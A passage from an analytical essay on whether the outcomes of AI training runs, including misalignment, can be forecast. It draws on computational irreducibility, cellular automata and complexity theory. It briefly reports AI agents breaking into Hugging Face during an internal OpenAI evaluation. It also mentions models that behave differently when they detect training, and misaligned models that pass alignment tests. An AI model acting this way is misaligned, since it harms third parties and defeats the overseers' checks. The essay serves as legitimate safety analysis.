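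The halting problem has little bearing on a training run, which stops after a number of steps chosen by the developer. It matters more for questions without a time limit, such as whether a finished system will ever do some harmful thing X. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum post, argues that no program can answer this question for all systems, because such a program could solve the halting problem. Given any machine, we could build a system that simulates it and does X if and only if the machine stops, then use the program to check whether the system will ever do X. The post acknowledges that people build reliable calculators even though no program can identify every possible calculator, but argues that developers must then show that their system never runs arbitrary computations. That demand is reasonable for a guarantee covering unlimited time, but less so for a system that stops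 after a fixed amount of work.

Tabatabaei Ghomi also considers readings based on speed, using a colony that starts from one bacterium, where every bacterium splits in two each generation and none die. Three algorithms give the size of the colony after n generations. Algorithm A follows the biology and adds one bacterium for each one already present. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation. Algorithm C calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, without finding every intermediate total.

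| Generations | A: additions | B: doublings | C: multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 30 | 7 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 | 8 |

Computer scientists compare algorithms by time complexity, which is how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. The number of operations grows like 2ⁿ for A, n for B and log n for C. A is therefore reducible, even though it is the most literal description of what the bacteria do.

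The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to take irreducibility to mean that no formula like C exists. But even if C were impossible, B would still predict A. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a stricter definition. Under their definition, a process is irreducible if no method has a better time complexity and every other method has to pass through something close to each of its intermediate steps. If A and B were the only algorithms, B would be irreducible in this sense.

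Time complexity ignores constant factors, however. A wasteful version of B that takes 100 operations per generation has the same time complexity as B, yet B finishes 100 times sooner and so predicts its result. Even A finishes before the wasteful version for the first nine generations. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition therefore guarantees unpredictability only as n grows without limit. Constant factors matter a great deal to a developer, though. A $200 million run could be irreducible and still be forecast for a hundredth of its cost, which would save $198 million.

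On another reading, a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The usual example is finding the shortest round trip through n towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to check every route through 100 towns. Faster exact methods have solved some maps with tens of thousands of towns, and approximate methods quickly find good routes on most maps. He also describes an experiment in which an amoeba found decent approximate solutions in time proportional to the number of towns.

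Approximate shortcuts exist for automata as well. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports training a transformer to predict rule 54, a class four automaton, many steps ahead. The model had too little computation to simulate every step. It learned to track gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and learned the rules for their collisions.

### The time hierarchy theorem

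The rigorous result closest to Wolfram's claim is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. For any reasonable time limit t(n), where n is the input length, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve within roughly that limit, but that no program can solve faster by a factor that grows more quickly than the logarithm of t(n).

The proof builds a program, D, that receives the text of a program, runs that program on its own text for up to t(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. If the program hasn't finished by then, D answers no. No program Q can give all of D's answers in far fewer steps, because when D receives the text of Q, it has time to run Q to the end and answer the opposite. The logarithm accounts for the extra work of running one program inside another.

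The theorem applies only to a predictor that must be right on every input. Q could be right on 99.99% of inputs without contradicting it.

An irreducibility claim also requires infinitely many inputs, because a lookup table can hold the answers to any finite list. A single run with a specified recipe and seed is only one input. If there are two outcome classes, one of two very short programs, "print intended" and "print misaligned", already forecasts that run correctly and instantly. Nobody knows which one, but a theorem about running time can't show that this is because the computation is hard. Irreducibility can only limit a general method that has to find the outcome class for many different recipes and seeds.

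### Which training runs have shortcuts

To forecast a run, such a method would have to determine the outcome class with less computation than gradient descent uses to carry out the run.

The result of some kinds of training can be calculated without running every step. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, every step multiplies the distance to the bottom by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. After 143,000 steps, the distance is its starting value times (1 − ηλ)¹⁴³⁰⁰⁰, which can be computed in 24 multiplications by repeated squaring. For infinitely wide lazy networks, a formula also gives the final output directly.

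Other kinds of training provably have no fast general shortcut, given an assumption that most computer scientists accept. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018) studies training in which each step uses a new loss function and moves the weights slightly down its slope. The weights can serve as a computer's memory and the sequence of losses as its program, so training can carry out any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even when the model is very simple. A method that quickly predicted the weights in every case could therefore be used to solve a wide range of problems that seem to have no fast solution. The same result holds for a common form of stochastic gradient descent that goes through the data in a fixed order.

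But the proof depends on someone choosing the data and their order to encode a hard computation. Developers who train on shuffled web text don't do that, and nobody has proved that their runs are hard to predict or ruled it out. The claim that ordinary runs are irreducible is a conjecture supported mostly by analogy. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) compares neural networks to cellular automata and hypothesizes that we can learn a network's abilities only by bringing them about. It borrows from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation.

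A process can be sensitive to tiny changes without being irreducible, so training's extreme sensitivity doesn't show that a run is irreducible. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step, yet the result after n steps can be calculated directly as the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number. Forecasting a sensitive process requires precise information, but the seed determines the initial weights exactly. Sensitivity does mean that a forecaster can't repeat a run with rougher arithmetic to save compute and expect the same final weights.

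### Wolfram on machine learning

Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies irreducibility to trained systems. Because real networks are hard to picture, he replaces them with rule arrays, grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. The choices of rule take the place of weights. Each training step changes the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it moves the result further from the target.

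One target was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training reached it easily, and different random sequences of changes gave different arrays. Some were simple, but most looked like a jumble that happened to work. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, with one cell of the second rule in the right place, but training usually didn't find it. He got similar results when he trained arrays to compute a mathematical function from examples. After 50,000 changes, an array could closely approximate the function, but he couldn't identify any mechanism.

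Wolfram concludes that even simple programs behave in a great variety of complicated ways, and that training picks out behaviour that happens to fit the target instead of building mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from stones that are lying around instead of making bricks to fit. In his view, irreducibility helps training by supplying the variety and by making the effects of small changes random enough that training rarely gets stuck. But it also means we shouldn't expect a general explanation of how a trained system works.

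Wolfram also argues that guaranteeing in advance what a system will do requires making it computationally reducible, which prevents it from making the richest use of computation, because that requires irreducible behaviour. He concedes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that observers can find without following each step, such as the gas laws. In large machine learning systems, such regularities appear in smooth training curves. Wolfram compares these curves to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity, and doubts whether they reveal much about how the system processes information. A science of machine learning would need pockets that match things people can measure and care about.

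Wolfram's evidence for irreducibility is mostly visual. He expects the trained arrays to be irreducible because they look complicated, but rule 90, which is reducible, can look complicated too. Networks trained on modular addition have learned a method that researchers can write down in a line of trigonometry. Wolfram's arrays are tiny, and he trained most of them by random changes, so they may be a poor guide to what gradient descent finds in large networks.

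His argument is also mainly about how finished systems compute, whereas a single-run forecast is about how training produces them. A tester can often run a finished model on an input in seconds, even if its computation is irreducible, but running an irreducible training process to see its result would take months. On training itself, the essay shows that different random choices lead to different solutions, but Wolfram expects these solutions to perform about equally well in most cases. One of his experiments suggests a limit to this. He trained small transformer-like models to continue a complicated curve, and different runs continued it differently beyond the training data.

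The trade-off is overstated if it means that nobody can guarantee anything about a computationally rich system. Rule 110 is universal, yet we know that a million rows below a single black cell, the left edge of its pattern will be exactly a million cells to the left of that cell. We also know that no cell to the right of the starting one will ever turn black. Both facts follow from a few entries in the rule. We don't know whether a property such as "does not deceive its users" could be as easy to guarantee for a trained network.

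Some pockets of reducibility also concern behaviour that people care about. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several dependable regularities, such as models forgetting what they learned before when retrained on new data, and language models reproducing passages of their training text. These regularities help a developer predict what any run will do, but they don't distinguish one run of a recipe from another.

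### Irreducibility and interpretability

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, uses irreducibility to argue against relying on interpretability research to predict what AI systems will do. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without following its motion in between, but an ecosystem's future depends on so many particular interactions that no simpler model can predict it. The post argues that an advanced AI system acting in the world will probably be like an ecosystem, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour in an environment is to run it in exactly that environment.

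The post cites the Human Brain Project as a cautionary tale. Hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted the project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up. The post still allows for coarse predictions. Ecologists, for example, can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest, though not which tree will fill a gap. According to the post, such predictions are likely to be narrow and will usually give the direction of an effect, not its size.

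One commenter replied that people can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, without running it, but can predict that it will win. Similarly, if researchers found that a system checks whether it is still in training and behaves differently when the answer changes, they would learn something important without predicting any particular action. Another commenter thought the argument would also rule out predicting people. Nobody can simulate a human brain, yet we usefully predict one another all the time from people's goals, habits and knowledge.

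The post's author agreed with the second commenter and made the narrower claim that predictions of intent based on a system's internals rest on assumptions that may fail in an unfamiliar environment. In a further reply, a commenter distinguished assumptions that are likely to hold from those guaranteed to hold. They argued that no science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, and that approximate models work much better in chemistry than in ecology. They also disliked the term "irreducibility" because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. Someone else defended the post, arguing that looking for a few kinds of misalignment that people can already imagine won't catch the dangers that arise from a system's long interaction with the world.

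These replies don't refute the narrower claim, but that claim concerns generalisation, and irreducibility adds little to it. The comparison with the brain is also weaker for forecasting training runs because, as another commenter pointed out, AI researchers know a network's exact wiring and learning rule, can read every weight, and can repeat an experiment on an identical copy.

### How much precision an outcome class needs

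Tabatabaei Ghomi reaches the same conclusion about degrees of predictability with a more formal argument. On every reading he considers, irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or are perfectly precise and certain. Successful scientific predictions never meet those standards. If failing to meet them made a phenomenon unpredictable, every natural phenomenon would be unpredictable and the term would be meaningless.

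To show how prediction comes in degrees, he compares two weather forecasters who make the same guesses over ten rainy days and are right on six. One is always 60% confident and the other always 90%. His version of the Brier score adds the errors for rain and for no rain, which gives them 0.48 and 0.66. The version used here for two outcome classes counts only one of those errors, which gives 0.24 and 0.33. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the first forecaster does barely better than that and the second does worse.

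Forecasting a run's outcome class requires far less detail than forecasting its final weights, but it isn't necessarily easier, because a question with two possible answers can be as hard as any. For example, each cell in rule 30's centre column is either black or white, and Wolfram offered a prize on the question of how hard it is to compute the nth cell. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, so a forecaster who knows only the proportion of black cells can do little better than a coin flip on a particular one.

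Forecasting the class may be nearly as hard as forecasting the weights if tiny changes late in training can still switch it. But if something measurable at the start settles the class, the forecaster can ignore the rest of the run. In the earlier example of two equally good features, the one with a small initial lead wins. A forecaster who measures that lead before training, with an error as large as the typical lead, will pick the winning feature 75% of the time, or about 97% of the time if the error is a tenth as large.

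Most of the remaining mistakes happen when the two features start almost level. In those runs a forecaster might have to follow training step by step to learn the result, as Wolfram would expect. But the forecaster could identify these runs from the measurement, give each a probability close to 50%, and still be confident about most of the others.

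## Whether irreducibility reaches the distribution

Irreducibility concerns following one process from one starting point. A distribution forecast leaves out most of what happens in any one run, so it might be possible even if every run is irreducible. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, point out that the pressure, volume and temperature of the air in an office follow a one-line law, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule beyond a few collisions. The outcomes of some training recipes may be predictable in the same way, but this can't be true of every recipe if training can carry out a long computation whose result is the same for every seed.

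### From rule 146 to rule 128

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for simple large-scale laws in the automata that Wolfram studied. They group the cells into blocks of N and replace each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed table P that discards information. Then they look for a new rule F that the coarse cells follow by themselves. If a is the starting row and f is one step of the original rule, F has to satisfy

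P(fᴺ(a)) = F(P(a))

for every possible a. The left side runs the original rule for N steps and then summarises the result. The right side summarises the starting row and then runs the coarse rule once. If the two sides always agree, they also agree after any number of coarse steps, so a forecaster who only wants the summary can discard the original row and run F.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. A new cell is black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and colour a block black only if all three of its cells are black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a new cell is black only if all three cells above it are black.

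This can be checked by hand. Three neighbouring cells depend on five cells in the row above. If all three are black, the leftmost can't have come from white-white-black, because the next cell would then come from a group starting white-black, which always gives white. It can't have come from black-white-white either, because the next cell would then have to come from white-white-black, making the third cell white. So all five cells above must be black. By the same reasoning, so must the seven cells above those and the nine above those, which make up three whole blocks. Conversely, nine black cells in a row leave seven, then five, then three. After three steps, a block is therefore black exactly when it and both its neighbours started out black.

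Rule 128 is easy to forecast. A stretch of 3,000 black cells in rule 146 loses one cell at each end per step, so it lasts about 1,500 steps whatever the cells around it do. Changing one of those surrounding cells can alter the pattern over an ever wider area, but it doesn't affect the coarse forecast if the cell's block is not solid black before or after the change. Forecasting training needs a summary that is unaffected by such differences, because even the smallest change to one weight leads to a different final model.

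Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules made from them by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They suspect that they missed the rest only because they lacked the computing power. There are 65,534 non-trivial ways to sort blocks of four cells into two colours, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

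### Summaries that are nearly empty

Some of the 240 successes carry almost no information. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld know to be provably irreducible, and they reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. They used blocks of five cells and coloured a block black only if its cells were white-black-white-black-white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so it can appear only in the starting row, and every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is correct for every starting row and for all time, but we learn from it only that one short pattern will be absent.

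Almost any automaton has an empty summary like this. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested 10,000 random rules for each combination of block size and number of colours. As the blocks grew, the share of rules with at least one block they could never produce approached 100%, and any such block gives a reduction to rule 0. So finding a predictable summary of an irreducible process is weak evidence that the process has a useful one.

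They also looked for summaries that colour half of the possible blocks black and half white, which rules out this trick. These became easier to find as the rule's table became more regular. The table for large blocks is always very regular, because a short program can generate it from the original rule. For blocks of ten cells, it has about a billion entries, all determined by the eight in the original table. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that this regularity is what makes useful summaries possible. The argument is weaker for training because, although gradient descent is a simple rule, a language model's recipe also includes trillions of words of text, which contain far more information than eight entries.

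Irreducible systems can have informative summaries too. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* describes an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict because the letters never affect them.

### Is a learned goal a useful summary?

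Once training is over, a goal can be an informative summary. If we know that a CoinRun agent runs to the right-hand end, we can predict what it will do on many levels it has never seen, without looking at its weights. In this respect a goal is more like the length of a black stretch in rule 146 than the missing pattern in rule 110.

Forecasting training from a goal also requires that half-trained agents with the same goal go on to acquire the same final goals, or at least the same mixture of them. This requirement is similar to the condition on P and F. Suppose two half-trained agents both head for red things, but one also has the beginnings of a circuit that detects doors. If further training turns that agent into a door-seeker and leaves the other as it is, "heads for red" is not enough to predict what comes next, and the forecaster has to add the circuit to the summary. The forecaster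 may need only a few such additions, or so many that the summary becomes nearly as detailed as the network.

Researchers could test this on small agents by collecting checkpoints with the same goal from many runs, finishing training from each one several times with different random choices, and comparing the final goals. If every checkpoint leads to the same distribution of final goals, the current goal is enough to predict that distribution at that stage of training. Otherwise, some other property of the checkpoints matters.

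Israeli and Goldenfeld discuss a case that resembles outcome classes more closely, a chaotic system with two attractors. An attractor is a set of states that draws in nearby states and keeps them. Tiny changes completely alter the system's path, but a coarse description can still record which attractor the path is circling. McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs, which ended in separate basins, may be similar. But this helps a forecaster only if there is a quick way to tell which attractor a given start leads to. If the starts that lead to each attractor are finely interwoven, finding out may require the whole run.

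These are all forecasts of a single process. The rule 128 forecast is correct for each starting row separately, so it corresponds to a less detailed forecast of a single run. A distribution forecast instead discards information by pooling all the starting points. Israeli and Goldenfeld remark that coarse or statistical information is usually enough in practice, but their experiments test only coarse information.

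### Random starts and noise

Work on cellular automata that start from random rows is closer to forecasting a distribution. *μ-Limit Sets of Cellular Automata from a Computational Complexity Perspective* (Boyer, Delacourt and colleagues, 2013) studies the patterns whose probability of appearing does not tend to zero over time.

Pooling random starts sometimes removes all the difficulty. Any automaton, however complicated, can be given an extra colour that spreads to every cell that touches it. If the automaton then has three colours and each starting cell is equally likely to have any of them, the chance that a given cell does not have the new colour after ten steps is (2/3)²¹, or about one in 5,000. The new colour eventually takes over every row that contains it. Rows that start without it still behave in the old, complicated way, but their share of all rows is zero.

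Symmetry can also give the distribution. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right when the space ahead is empty. Boyer and colleagues note that random rows settle into two alternating patterns, black-white-black-white and white-black-white-black. Shifting the starting row by one cell swaps the two patterns, and the shifted row is just as likely as the original, so each pattern has a 50% chance of appearing at any given place.

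But no method works for every automaton. Earlier research had proved that no program can decide, for every automaton, whether its typical long-run patterns have a given property, unless the property holds for all automata or for none. Boyer and colleagues proved that these questions are even harder than the halting problem. Their proofs use automata that organise themselves from a random row and then carry out a chosen computation, so a random start doesn't necessarily prevent computation. *Characterisation of sets of limit measures after iteration of a cellular automaton* (2013) proves a similar theorem about long-run probabilities by constructing, for any Turing machine, an automaton whose probabilities have a given property if and only if the machine halts. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) reports that no program can compute the typical long-run statistics of a certain simple system.

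A small amount of random noise, however, can make such a system's long-run statistics efficiently computable, even though it makes the system's short-term behaviour harder to predict (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012, *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*). *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) finds that any amount of noise is enough to make these statistics computable. Intuitively, a long computation has to store its intermediate results reliably, and noise corrupts them.

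These results support the claim that irreducibility threatens only the single-run forecast, because noise makes the distribution easier to forecast and the single run harder. But they describe a system that runs for an unlimited time, whereas training stops after a set number of steps. Two runs can stay in separate basins until the end because the noise doesn't have time to mix them. The fixed number of steps also weakens the impossibility theorems, because a forecaster could in principle train with every seed and count the results. The question is then how much computation it takes to find the share of seeds that lead to each outcome.

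### Four questions about the seeds

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. To apply it here, we assume that training can carry out any efficient computation. This assumption is consistent with *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020), which proves that training a specially built network can match any efficient learning algorithm. The forecaster receives a description of a recipe and must answer a question about its seeds, using a method that works for every recipe.

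Running the training once shows whether a given seed ends in class c. Deciding this is a problem in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Deciding whether any seed ends in class c is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which the evidence for a "yes" can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is a seed, which takes one run to check. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether a round trip through a set of towns can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A training recipe could treat the seed as a proposed route, measure its length during training, and end in class c only if the route is short enough. Some seed then ends in class c exactly when a short enough route exists. Most computer scientists think that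 no efficient method for NP-complete problems exists.

Deciding whether more than half of the seeds end in class c is PP-complete. A problem is in PP if some fast program that flips coins answers "yes" on more than half of all possible sequences of flips exactly when "yes" is correct. Here the seed supplies the coin flips. The problem is at least as hard as deciding whether any seed ends in class c. Suppose we add one bit to the seed of any recipe. If the bit is 1, the new recipe goes straight to class c, and if it is 0, it runs the old recipe. If a share p of the old seeds end in class c, the new share is 1/2 + p/2, which is more than half exactly when at least one old seed ends in class c.

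**Is the share below 1/3 or above 2/3, given that it is one or the other?** A forecaster can run randomly chosen seeds and go with the majority result. With 83 runs, the chance of a wrong answer is below 1%, regardless of how long the training or the seed is, and with 166 runs it is below one in 10,000. This kind of problem belongs to BPP, the class of problems that fast randomized programs can solve with a small chance of error.

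The last two questions require different amounts of computation because they require different precision. Suppose the old recipe has a 100-bit seed and exactly one seed ends in class c. The new share is then above one half by only 2⁻¹⁰¹, and a forecaster who sampled seeds would need around 10⁶⁰ runs to detect the difference. A developer would rarely care whether a share is slightly above or below one half. But it may matter a great deal whether a dangerous outcome has a tiny share or none, and deciding that is NP-complete in general.

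Answering even the easy question about the distribution takes dozens of runs, while the single-run question takes one. By this measure, the distribution is harder to forecast. The claim that irreducibility does not apply to the distribution therefore depends on finding the share of runs with a given outcome by a shortcut that takes less computation than a run.

No such shortcut can work for every recipe. Any long computation that ends in yes or no can be turned into a recipe that carries it out and ignores the seed. The share of seeds that end in "yes" is then either 0 or 1, so even a rough estimate of it gives the result of the computation. Apart from the time needed to translate the computation into a recipe, a general shortcut for estimating shares would be a shortcut for all computations, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

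### Hard recipes and ordinary ones

These worst-case results show that, if training can carry out any efficient computation, some recipes defeat every quick method. They don't show that developers use any of those recipes.

Abbe and Sandon built a network whose non-random starting weights make it work like a computer. Each training step uses one example, which comes with two extra random bits that serve as coin flips for the algorithm the network imitates. This is one way a seed could steer a computation. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs a loss function that makes a version of gradient descent trace the steps of a Turing machine, but nobody trains language models in either of these ways.

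Many useful methods have very hard worst cases. Data analysts use k-means every day to sort data into groups, yet *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* notes that computing its final outcome is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and mathematicians believe they are much harder than NP-complete ones.

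Abbe and Sandon also proved that some forms of training can't imitate every algorithm. Their main example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of −1s in a hidden set of input positions is even or odd. A network can learn parities from single examples, but it fails when every step averages over all possible examples and adds a little noise. The average mixes the information from different examples so thoroughly that the noise drowns what is left. Their general bound is

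accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of examples in each batch, and J is the total distance the gradients would push the weights if the labels were random. C measures how similar two randomly chosen target functions are on average. For parities of 100 bits, C is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If J/σ is a million and batch size is unlimited, accuracy on new examples is at most about 53%.

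This theorem is itself a distribution forecast. It predicts, without anyone training a model, that nearly every run will do little better than guessing, whatever its starting weights. The outcome is easy to predict because training in this setting can't carry out arbitrary computations. But the bound is only informative when the batches are enormous. With m = 10,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the upper limit is far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Neither theorem settles how hard it is to forecast the results of real recipes, which use random starting weights, batches of more than one example and slightly imprecise arithmetic.

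### Four combinations

Either forecast can be easy or hard independently of the other. In the table, "easy" means a forecast needs only a modest amount of computing, and "hard" means every known method needs a very large amount.

| | Single run easy | Single run hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Distribution easy** | A bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, which every seed reaches | Two mirror-image solutions, each reached by exactly half of the seeds |
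| **Distribution hard** | A quick run with a very rare outcome, whose exact share is too small to count | A long computation whose result no seed changes |

The bowl needs little explanation, because every run ends at the same point and a formula gives its location.

For the mirror-image case, suppose the recipe for the maze agents that could find a yellow line by its red or its green light treats the two colour channels exactly alike. Swapping the channels everywhere, in the starting weights and in every random choice, turns a run that learns red into an equally likely run that learns green. The seeds therefore come in pairs with opposite results, so each result has a share of exactly 50%. The claim about irreducibility describes this situation, where the shares are known but a long series of small accidents may determine which result a particular seed gives.

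When an outcome is rare, a single run can be easier to determine than the distribution. Suppose a tiny network trains in one second and one seed in 10¹⁵ gives a strange result. Anyone can run a given seed to see what it does, but seeing the strange result even once would take about 32 million years of training on average, and measuring its frequency accurately would take far longer. A forecaster can still say that it almost never happens. That may be enough for a harmless outcome, but not for one so dangerous that a frequency of one in a million would be unacceptable.

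In the final case, a recipe might encode a computation that takes months, such as finding the colour of a very distant cell in rule 30's centre column, assuming rule 30 has no shortcut. Every seed gives the same colour, but finding the distribution takes as much work as the run itself. After one run, the developer can forecast all the others without more computation, but the agreement between seeds doesn't help forecast that first run, and the developer may not know beforehand that the seeds agree.

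### What the defenders of a theory reply

Simon and colleagues answer several arguments that a theory of deep learning is impossible or not worth the effort. One is that competent researchers have been looking for decades and would have found a theory by now. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that some of the regularities worth explaining appeared only when models became very large, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. This is a good answer to an argument from past failure, but it doesn't address an argument from irreducibility, which implies that more time and more researchers wouldn't help.

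Another objection is that theorists understand only systems that are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of those models is a long way off, but they point to partial theories that already help, such as rules for choosing a large model's settings based on small models. Forecasters can use partial theories too, since they can predict one property of the outcome without predicting the rest.

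Sceptics also object that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture. Simon and colleagues expect interpretability research to connect the two levels, but they concede that meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. Their example is a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. A learned goal may be just as hard to describe.

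Simon and colleagues focus on typical cases rather than the worst case, which is the part of their programme most relevant to irreducibility. They also expect their theory to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. The hardness proofs use handcrafted recipes, so they don't contradict this programme.

There is also some evidence that ordinary training is less sensitive to details than the hardness proofs allow. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random input. But they cite a recent finding that the apparent similarity between networks' internal representations depends on how researchers measure it. Like agreement between seeds, similarity between networks helps a forecaster only after someone has trained one of the networks.

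Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of deep learning, while some sceptics say it needs only the first. In the proof about online gradient descent, the sequence of training examples acts as the program that makes the result hard to predict. To rule out the same difficulty in an ordinary recipe, a theory would have to explain what property of natural text keeps it from acting as such a program.

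## Which forecast alignment decisions need

A developer choosing between two training recipes has no model to test yet, so they need to know what share of each recipe's runs would produce a misaligned model. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model can test it to find out whether that particular run went wrong. But tests miss some misaligned models, so this developer also needs to know how common misaligned models are among such runs to judge how much a passed test means.

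### Before the run

Suppose recipe A gives a misaligned model on 5% of seeds, recipe B does so on 50%, and they are otherwise equally good. A developer who can't predict the result of the next seed under either recipe should choose A based on these rates alone. A forecast for one seed would be of limited use. If the developer learned that seed 7 gives a good model under recipe B, they could train with that seed, but a late correction to the data or a move to another type of chip would make it a different run, and the forecast would no longer apply.

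A method that could forecast single runs using little compute would be much more useful than one that forecasts only the distribution, because a developer could also get the distribution by applying it to 300 seeds and counting the results. Nobody has such a method for large models.

Whether to start a run at all also depends on the share. Suppose a released misaligned model does 100 times as much harm as a good model does good. If the developer releases the model without testing it, the run is worth starting only if p is below about 1%, even ignoring the cost of the run. If the developer first applies a test that catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, the limit rises to about 8%.

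These limits count only harm after release, but a model can also do harm during training or testing. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

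A test at the end of training comes too late to prevent such harm, so the developer has to decide how tightly to contain a run before knowing how it will turn out. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. That precaution makes sense if a bad outcome is reasonably likely, even if the developer doesn't know which run will be bad.

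### During and after the run

A developer halfway through a training run needs to know what share of the runs that could continue from the current checkpoint would end badly. Suppose a run of recipe A costs $200 million, and halfway through, the developer finds a warning sign that raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to 50%. They can finish the run for another $100 million or start again with a new seed. Either way, they will apply the 90% test to the finished model and train another from scratch if it fails.

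Finishing the run costs about $216 million on average, counting any retraining, about $17 million less than the $233 million for starting again. But the developer eventually releases a misaligned model about 5.3% of the time if they finish the run, about nine times the 0.6% rate if they start again.

A release decision concerns one model. If the developer knew for certain that this model had the intended goal, the share of the recipe's training runs that produce that goal would be irrelevant, even if 99% of the other runs went wrong. The share would matter again only when the developer trained a successor.

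### Many developers, one recipe

A regulator deciding whether to allow a recipe, or a laboratory deciding whether to publish one, has to think about every run that others will carry out. If n developers each train one model with their own seeds, the chance that at least one model is misaligned is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer does one training run, and each run independently has a probability p = 0.05 of a bad outcome, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 5% for one developer, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. To keep that chance at 5% for fifty developers, p would have to be about one in a thousand.

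The formula assumes that the true value of p is 0.05. A forecaster may instead give 5% as an average over several possible values of p. This distinction doesn't matter for one developer, but it matters a lot for fifty.

| What the forecaster believes | 1 run | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe goes wrong on 5% of seeds | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| The recipe goes wrong on either 0% or 10% of seeds, with equal probability | 5% | 33% | 50% |
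| There is a 5% chance that every seed goes wrong and a 95% chance that none does | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A regulator who holds the last belief could let one developer go first and learn nearly everything from that run, if someone can tell whether its model is misaligned. Under the first belief, one good result is very weak evidence about the next 49.

If fifty companies use copies of one finished model, all the copies come from the same training run, so with p = 0.05 there is a 5% chance that all fifty companies have a misaligned model and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of affected companies is 2.5, the same as if each company trained its own model. Separate runs are more dangerous if a single misaligned model can cause a catastrophe, while a shared model is more dangerous if the harm requires many systems to fail together.

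### Train, test, discard

Matt MacDermott's forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with a list of ideas for training aligned AI, 90% of which don't work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They train a model using a random idea, discard it if it fails the test, and repeat until one passes. The same calculation applies when the models differ by random seed instead of by training idea.

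A misaligned model comes out and passes with probability p × 0.1, and a good model comes out and passes with probability (1 − p) × 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model is misaligned is

0.1p / [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)].

| Share of misaligned runs, p | Share of runs that pass | Passing models that are misaligned | Average number of runs until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
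| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

MacDermott's example is the row with p = 0.9. Allowing more retries doesn't change the third column, because the chance of getting a misaligned model that passes is the same on every run, and so is the chance of getting a good one that passes. Retries only make it more likely that the developer ends up with a passing model. If every run is misaligned, the developer will train ten models on average to get one that passes, and that model will be misaligned.

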